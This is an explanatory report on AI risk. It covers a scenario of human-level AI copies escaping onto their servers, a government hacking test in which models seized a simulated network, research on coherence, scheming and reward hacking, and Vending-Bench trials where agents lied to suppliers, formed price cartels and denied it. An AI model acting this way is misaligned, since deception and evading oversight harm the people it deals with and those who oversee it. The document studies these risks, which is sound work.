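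This sort of selection rewards finishing the assigned task, as the makers intended. An agent can work on a task all day without having any goal that lasts into the next day. One commenter on AI risk argued that evolution selected for the ability to make long plans to dominate other people because our ancestors gained from such plans. The first general AIs, in this view, may train in settings where those plans aren't rewarded.

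Grace adds that customers have reasons to avoid strongly goal-driven AI. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If a strongly goal-driven AI is hard to control, its owner suffers some of the side effects and has a reason to buy a less goal-driven one. She concedes that buyers will still accept more risk than is good for society, since other people bear part of the harm. Her argument also depends on the owner noticing the side effects, and a ruined order is easier to notice than a security rule that the agent quietly broke while getting a good result.

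### Many copies of an ordinary mind

David Udell, in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a hard takeoff. He supposes that adding data and chips improves AI only slowly, so systems stay near human level for a good while. Some researchers would welcome that period as a fairly safe chance to learn how to align AI, but Udell suspects it could be fatal.

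Udell starts with ems, imagined computer emulations of human brains. An em would be no cleverer than the person it came from, but its owner could run many copies of it very fast. The copies would share values, so they might work together extraordinarily well. They could test drugs and brain surgery on one another to become smarter. Even if that failed, they could run many laboratories at high speed and develop something lethal. Udell thinks a roughly human-level AI could do the same if it took control of the servers it runs on. Running many copies might take far less computing power than training a cleverer successor, so an escaped AI might get enough of it.

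Grace's argument that people owe their power mainly to sharing and accumulating discoveries, rather than to individual genius, supports Udell's case. She notes that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. One AI somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore not suddenly outdo a whole society. But ten thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as a hundred thousand people.

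A commenter objected that Udell was no longer describing human-level AI, because a crowd of copies that thinks at computer speed and coordinates perfectly is like all of humanity put together, which is a superintelligence by any reasonable standard. The commenter added that nobody knows whether the first human-level AI would be fast, and that it might run fifty times slower than a person for decades.

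The complaint about the label is fair, but it does little to reduce the danger. If the computers that trained one human-level system can immediately run thousands of copies of it, a superhuman workforce arrives at about the same time as the first human-level system. The doubt about speed now looks much weaker. In tests announced in December 2026, a median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in 15.4 hours. That is more than a thousand tokens a second, and the run cost $168.

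Coordination is a weaker part of the argument. Two emulations of the same person's brain would remember the same childhood and love the same people. Copies of a language model are more like strangers with the same education, unless they share a purpose that persists across all the customers they work for. Large projects also require physical work. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and copies without bodies would have to hire or trick people into doing that work, or build machines to do it.

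Large companies are the closest thing we have to Udell's colony, and Grace argues that the case for catastrophe proves too much because it would apply to them as well. Companies pursue goals that differ from the public's and are far more capable than any individual, yet they have not destroyed the world. One explanation, as she recognises, is that companies consist of people, who can refuse an order or call a journalist. The copies in a colony would not do this unless their makers had succeeded in training them to object.

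### What the December 2026 hacking test showed

Udell's scenario begins with an AI taking over its own servers, so the AI's hacking skill matters. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest hacking exercise. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the exercise simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the Institute's earlier simulations, it contained no planted way in. The testers gave each model one objective, administrative control of the research part of the network, and left it to work out how to achieve it.

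Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short one further run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Earlier in the year, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

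The conditions favoured the attackers. The Institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the Institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. But the Institute noted that bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide might have improved the results.

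Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Help Net Security also quotes his estimate that openly downloadable models will probably have similar skills during 2027. Developers cannot withdraw these models once people have downloaded them.

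This is strong evidence against the idea that early systems will bungle every ambitious attack. The models kept working on a difficult, unfamiliar project for many hours, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. The evidence bears on titotal's lower threshold, where an AI can seriously try to get out, but has little bearing on whether one could defeat humanity afterwards. It also doesn't show that these models could escape from OpenAI, whose security staff would presumably be watching.

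The testers supplied the goal, so the test was not designed to reveal motive. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability has the same limit. Under one of its two criteria, a model qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", so a model that would never attack anything unless asked could still qualify.

Evidence about what GPT-6 Astra does without being asked is mixed. OpenAI reports that it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, however, AISI found that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services the victims rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the two organisations tested the model in different situations, but neither measures how it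 would behave in every job a customer might give it. A model that can break into a network could do so to finish an ordinary assignment when a locked system blocks the permitted route. Whether it does depends on how firmly its training has taught it to stop and ask.

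## Do AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

An AI that can break into a company's network is a greater threat if it also keeps pursuing a goal of its own for days. The money-pump argument doesn't prove that capable systems will be that consistent, so researchers have tried to measure whether they are. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they used "consistency" to mean different things. Some tested whether a model repeats its answers, some whether its choices are compatible with one another, and some whether it can stay on a long task until it finishes.

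### The hot mess theory

Most arguments for AI catastrophe assume that a much more intelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", pursuing a single goal more consistently than any person or institution does. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted this and proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He noted that humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He added that when language models misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal, and that their behaviour depended on chance and small details of wording.

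If he is right, problems should be easier to notice early. A misaligned but coherent AI might seem cooperative until its aim diverged from human interests, while an incoherent one would misbehave openly at every stage of development.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew who had a doctorate or were working on one, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted the whole list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. One of the sorters had also helped make the list. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the starting order and didn't tell the sorters his hypothesis. Nobody sorted by both qualities, so no one could make the two rankings fit a theory about how they are related.

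One group ranked living creatures, organisations and models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entries ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence lasts in a species only if the animals use it well.

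The survey measured raters' impressions, however. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, probably because they understood the question differently. The question asked both how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first part because it does only one thing. Google today pursues many more projects than it did with ten employees, so a single goal describes it less well, but it gets far more done. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that clever animals may only look erratic. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have reasons that people find harder to follow. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

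He also saw that a less coherent entity could be more powerful, because its effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a system with capability 10 that applies 90% of it scores 9, while one with capability 100 that applies half scores 50. So even if the hot mess theory is true, the smarter system could still be more dangerous, just as people threaten orcas far more than nematode worms do.

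### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein then joined a project, run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, that used measurements instead of impressions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same task many times and calculated how much of its error was the same each time.

Suppose that the right order for a pharmacy is 100 boxes, and that an agent places the order four times under the same conditions. If it orders 110 boxes every time, its error is entirely systematic. Statisticians call this bias. If it orders 90, 110, 90 and 110, its average is right and its error is all scatter, which they call variance. The average squared error is 100 in both cases. In general:

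Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. If the agent orders 100, 120, 100 and 120 boxes, its average is 110, so the squared bias is 100, the variance is 100 and the average squared error is 200. Squared bias and variance always add up to the average squared error because each error is (answer − average) + (average − right answer). When we square that sum, the cross term averages to zero, since deviations from an average cancel out.

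Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The agent that always orders 110 boxes scores 0, the one that alternates around the right answer scores 1, and the last one scores 0.5. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. They compare a low score to the classic fear of an AI that reliably pursues the wrong thing, and a high score to a hot mess. The randomness comes from running the same model several times, sometimes with different worked examples in its instructions, rather than from training a model several times, as is usual in textbooks.

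Multiple-choice questions need a different formula, because there is no such thing as an average of B and D. The team asked the leading models to give a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt instead of answering B on one occasion and D on the next. The error is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. It splits in the same way:

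Expected cross-entropy = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model's forecast on one run, and *f̄* is its typical forecast over all runs, which the team calculates as a geometric mean. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. A simpler method based on squared differences between probabilities gave similar results.

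### The pass/fail case

The ratio behaves oddly on a task that a model can only pass or fail. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the ideal result is 1, and let *p* be the probability of a pass. The average result is *p*, which falls short of the ideal by 1 − *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance of a pass/fail result is *p*(1 − *p*). Adding them gives the total error:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *p* + *p*) = 1 − *p*

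Dividing the variance by this total leaves *p*. On a pass/fail task, error-incoherence is simply the success rate.

| Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The ratio can rise simply because a model has improved. A model that fails 90% of the time scores 0.1, which sounds purposeful, but if it improves until it succeeds 90% of the time, it scores 0.9, which sounds like a hot mess.

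The ratio also doesn't reflect how a run fails. METR caught OpenAI's o3 hacking its rewards in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. A model that failed only in this way, and at this rate, would score 0.993, close to the maximum, even though each failure was skilful and served the same end.

The paper's own measures capture more than this. When there are several options, the ratio can distinguish a model that always picks the same wrong answer from one that picks different wrong answers. For coding, the team recorded the result of every unit test, a small automatic check on one part of a program. The algebra above still applies to each test, so the combined score is an average of the pass rates that gives most weight to the tests the model fails most often. If two models each pass half the tests overall, one that passes the same half every time scores 0, and one that passes every test half the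 time scores 0.5. But a model that always fails a test because it doesn't know how to pass gets the same score as one that always fails it on purpose.

### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, all of which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The tests were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (500 real problems in published software for agents to fix), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the team picked that example because it was among the most erratic.

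Errors became less consistent as the models thought for longer or took more actions. This held for every model and every type of test, and Hägele and colleagues consider it their most robust finding. Part of this is expected, because models think longest about hard questions and make more slips on them. The team therefore also split attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence.

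Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. The team compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a hypothetical example, if a model's squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and its variance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its answers vary less and its total error drops from 0.6 to 0.2. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5, because the bias shrank faster than the variance. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

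The team also trained small models to act as optimisers, programs that move step by step towards a goal. The goal was the lowest point of a long, narrow valley defined by a function of four variables. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the next step of a hand-written program that walked downhill from 20,000 starting points. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. As the models got larger, they got closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The team concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

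This test is unusually clean because the goal is known, but it is very different from an agent doing real work. Every training example demonstrated the same correct goal, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. Each model also always chose its most likely next digit, so the scatter came from the different starting points rather than from the random sampling that can make a chatbot answer the same question differently.

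Pooling answers made errors more consistent. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias didn't change. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 30 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to about 0.09. This is of limited use once an agent acts, since it can't send a customer 30 different emails and average them. But copies of a model could vote on a plan before any of them carried it out, which could make the group more consistent than a single copy. Letting models think for longer also helped slightly, though not for Sonnet 4.

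All of these tests had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that when a training score fails to capture what people want, the mismatch will come to cause most of the errors in capable models, because a better model pursues the score more faithfully. Reward hacking is an error of this kind, so they think researchers should give it relatively more attention than the possibility that an AI will perfectly pursue a goal nobody trained it to have.

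### The critics and the change of name

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the paper defined "incoherence" technically but drew conclusions that relied on the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as highly incoherent even though it almost never made mistakes. That score is no reason to think the model couldn't pursue a goal against people's interests. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

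RobertM also thought the paper had emphasised the wrong results. He wrote that in most comparisons between model sizes, the larger models were at least as coherent. Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent only on the hardest group. He dismissed the valley experiment because the small models missed the bottom through lack of ability, not because they leaned towards another goal, so their bias had nothing to do with misalignment. One commenter replied that the experiment was still evidence, though perhaps weak, that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it.

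Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock, paper, scissors player has to be unpredictable, and a writer who produces the same story every time isn't much use. A powerful agent might therefore vary its behaviour a great deal without being confused.

Hägele's team agreed with some of this. One member apologised for the blog post accompanying the paper, which he said they had put together too hastily, but he defended the paper itself. He argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but don't try to change how it divides into bias and variance, so measuring that division is informative. He also thought that patterns measured across models of different sizes would predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments would. He preferred a model with high variance and low bias, because any goal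 it picked up by accident would differ from copy to copy and from hour to hour.

The two sides' most useful disagreement was about schemers, AIs that behave well while hiding another aim. RobertM said that a schemer would look friendly but incoherent while anyone was measuring it. The team member answered that a schemer would count as bias, because it would consistently achieve the wrong outcome. Each is right in a different case, because a schemer shows up as bias if it acts on its aim during a test but doesn't show up at all if it waits until the test is over.

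The paper also argues that reliable optimisers are vanishingly rare among the systems a model could turn into, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. RobertM answered with a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, which said that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces them anyway because it aims at them. The team member agreed and said this was the point, since every useful property takes work. But AI companies are working hard on agents that stay on course through long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect early systems to be unable to do this.

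A later critic questioned the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. On some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Long attempts would then scatter among more answers because of the question rather than the model, and similar accuracy in the two groups doesn't rule this out. The criticism weakens the claim that thinking longer makes a model more erratic. It affects the forecast that errors on long, hard jobs will be scattered less, since that forecast can hold whether the scatter comes from the job or the model.

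The team also changed their wording. The earlier conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised paper says "the more incoherent their failures become" and calls the quantity error-incoherence. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The new name makes it clearer that the measure describes a model's errors rather than its behavior as a whole. It doesn't show how consistently a model behaves when it succeeds, which matters a great deal if it succeeds at something harmful.

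### Do a model's choices fit together?

Another line of research studies models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, gave models choices between described outcomes and checked whether a single utility scale could account for their answers. No scale can if the preferences run in a circle, like those of the agent that kept paying to move between three cities. The paper also looked at gambles, because a consistent maximiser should value an even chance of two outcomes at the average of their separate values.

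Mazeika's team found that the more capable the model, the better its choices fitted a single scale. They concluded that large models develop value systems of their own, and that developers who adjust only a model's outward behaviour may not be able to steer it as it becomes more autonomous. This finding is compatible with the hot mess theory, though the two seem to conflict. Mazeika's team studied whether a model's different choices agree with each other, while Hägele's studied whether a model repeats the same mistakes. Someone who likes two films equally could flip a coin between them every Friday and still have consistent tastes.

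The fit is weaker evidence about danger than it seems. The method makes a model choose between two options even if it has no preference, so it can hide the kind of gap Thornley described with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. It also measures only stated preferences, and a more capable model may answer a questionnaire more consistently because it understands the questions better, even if it doesn't hold the preferences it states. And a scale that fits a set of choices doesn't show whether the model would work to bring about the outcomes at the top of it, as Shah's twitching robot illustrates. A stronger test would be whether an agent with tools gives something up to get what it says it prefers, and does so again the next day in a different job.

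Growing consistency among a model's answers is still a reason for some concern. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence started to increase together, people should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

An agent needs some consistency to finish a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each of over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

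A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. But METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. To succeed, an agent has to keep its actions working together towards the goal.

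Agents have improved greatly by this measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

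We can estimate what such growth might mean for consistency with a simple model, in which every minute of human work carries the same chance of a slip and one slip ruins the job. An agent that finishes 4-minute tasks half the time would then have about a 16% chance of slipping per minute, while one that finishes 12-hour tasks half the time would have only about a 0.1% chance. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so they may slip much more often than that and still finish.

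On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The simple model, in which random slips cause all failures, doesn't fit this result either, because it implies mixed results on nearly every task of a given length. If the mixed third succeeded half the time, the total error per three tasks would be 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the variance would be 0.25, so the pass/fail formula would give an error-incoherence of about 0.17. With the same overall success rate, but with each task passed half the time, the score would have been 0.5. Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were therefore repeatable. That doesn't suggest a hidden purpose, since an agent also fails every time when it lacks a skill.

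Researchers have questioned both the individual horizons and the trend. According to Lee, METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

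Equal distances on METR's chart may not represent equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for them. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

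The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a more basic complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a graph of 50% success shows nothing about reliability, which he considers the central problem with this kind of AI. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are considerably shorter but follow a similar trend. It hasn't published them for 99%, because that would take many more tasks. Marcus is right that nobody should trust a payroll to an agent that succeeds half the time, but an attacker that can retry needs far less reliability.

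METR released its latest results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

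The models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits titotal's contrast between Go and driving, since training is harder where no computer can quickly check the result. These failures are better evidence of poor judgment than of unsteady aims, because a model can produce useless test designs consistently. An early system could therefore work steadily through a job that takes an expert days while judging poorly whether the job was worth doing.

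## What mistakes have AI agents made in practice?

METR's time horizons measure whether agents finish a job, not how they fail. An agent that forgets what it ordered and an agent that forges a receipt both count as failures, though forging a receipt is much more worrying. One way to find out whether the kinds of failure have changed is to compare many generations of models on a job they have all attempted, such as running a simulated vending machine.

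### Vending-Bench in 2025

The simulation comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. It finds real wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email and sets its prices. A second AI agent plays the person who fills the machine and collects the cash, and another model writes the wholesalers' replies. The simulated customers buy less when prices are high, and more on a sunny weekend in June than on a wet Monday in February. The agent's final score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

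Each step is easy, so the test mostly measures whether the agent can keep going. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. A person who had never seen the task made $844 in five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model failed in some runs. Backlund and Petersson expected people to be much more consistent, though they tested only one person, once, and relied partly on that person's opinion that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

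Most of the breakdowns began with the same small error about deliveries. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, although they sometimes came later in the day. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported that there was nothing to fill it with. The agents then invented explanations and acted on them, where a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

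In its shortest run, Sonnet also misread the rules and thought ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When automatic messages prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was physically nonexistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, shortly before its goods arrived, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. The deadlines in its legal threats shrank from 30 days to one second, and it demanded $30,926.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing that it was using a tool without using it, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

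All of these agents were confused, but at least one still pursued a goal. Haiku sought its refund day after day, which made sense given its mistaken premise. If it had been able to file lawsuits or freeze a bank account, the wholesaler would have suffered a loss because Haiku checked the inventory too early.

The agents seem to have failed mainly by misjudging their situation and then never questioning that judgment. Limited memory does not appear to be the main cause, although each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history, plus any notes it looked up. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. On average, Sonnet stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation across nine models was only 0.17, though nine averages are a small sample. In a separate experiment,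 agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one.

### The same business in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* later made the job harder. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has a full simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance, so dollar scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. The change in behaviour is clear, though. In 2025 every leading model became much less active after about 120 days, while the best models of 2026 keep working at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515.

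AI agents still make confused mistakes. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted in the same article, thinks models have gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of their situation.

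That understanding made other kinds of failure possible. In early 2026, in a version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. An agent that can't tell whether its drinks have arrived would be unlikely to keep up a deception for that long.

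A false statement can be a slip of memory, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule isn't perfect, because a model can overlook a number that is in front of it, but some cases leave little doubt. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00, but it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

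Andon Labs ran each model alone five or six times and also had some models compete against one another.

| Model | Average final balance, working alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy |
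| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

The most successful model was honest, so the job doesn't require fraud, but competition between developers may not eliminate fraud. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, the honest model is ahead by only about $380, much less than the variation between runs, so a customer who looked only at the money would have almost no reason to prefer it.

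Misconduct hasn't risen steadily with ability, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of the bad practices of earlier Claude models. It kept only price-fixing, which it did less often, and it also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deceptive tactics returned in Fable 5, the next model tested in the series. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The later Opus 5.5 did not collude but still lied. Developers seem able to reduce a particular kind of misconduct, at least for one model, without making the model honest in general.

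The instructions account for some of this. Andon Labs tells the agents that their primary goal is profit and that it will judge them solely on their bank balance. The agents pursued that goal but chose the wrong means, as o3 did when it replaced the grading code. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's own tests, where Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". Real companies do give agents targets like this, though most would also want them to avoid illegal conduct such as price-fixing.

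There are two more reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Backlund and Petersson looked for the causes of breakdowns in their records but didn't report a systematic search for lies, so the models of 2025 may have told some that nobody counted. The newer test also rewards hard bargaining with untrustworthy suppliers, which gives an agent more occasions to lie. The evidence that agents have become less confused is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misbehave more. A model may also treat a simulated supplier as a character in a game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* similarly warns that the simulation doesn't prove that Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business.

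### Anthropic's real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the business with real goods in Project Vend. In 2025, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that they named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees could talk it into selling things far below cost, particularly cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

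Claudius's oddest episode had nothing to do with trade. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent several emails to the company's security staff. It eventually decided that the episode had been an April Fools' joke, made up a meeting with security to support this explanation, and went back to normal. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or how Claudius recovered.

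A second phase used stronger models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable but still ran into legal problems, and that people could still manipulate it.

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom then tried its own kiosk, with one agent running it and another acting as chief executive. Starting with $1,000, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and at one point announced that everything was free. The team stopped the trial after three weeks, according to Wilkins's *King Claudius*. The OECD's incident monitor puts the losses from these trials at over $1,000 in *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).

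These agents failed in a different way from both groups in the simulation. They mostly had correct information about their stock, but they were too accommodating to the people they talked to. The chief executive did not prevent this, perhaps because it was a similar model with the same weakness. On the scale of harm, the result was a nuisance with some local damage, and it was small because the shops were small. An agent that can be talked into giving away tungsten cubes would do much more harm if it approved loans.

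All of these trials had started by December 2025, before the release of the models that Andon Labs has caught lying most often, so they can't show whether a model that cheats simulated suppliers would also cheat real ones.

### METR's investigation of four AI companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR studied agents doing real work inside the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used agents, how they monitored the agents and how quickly their models were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

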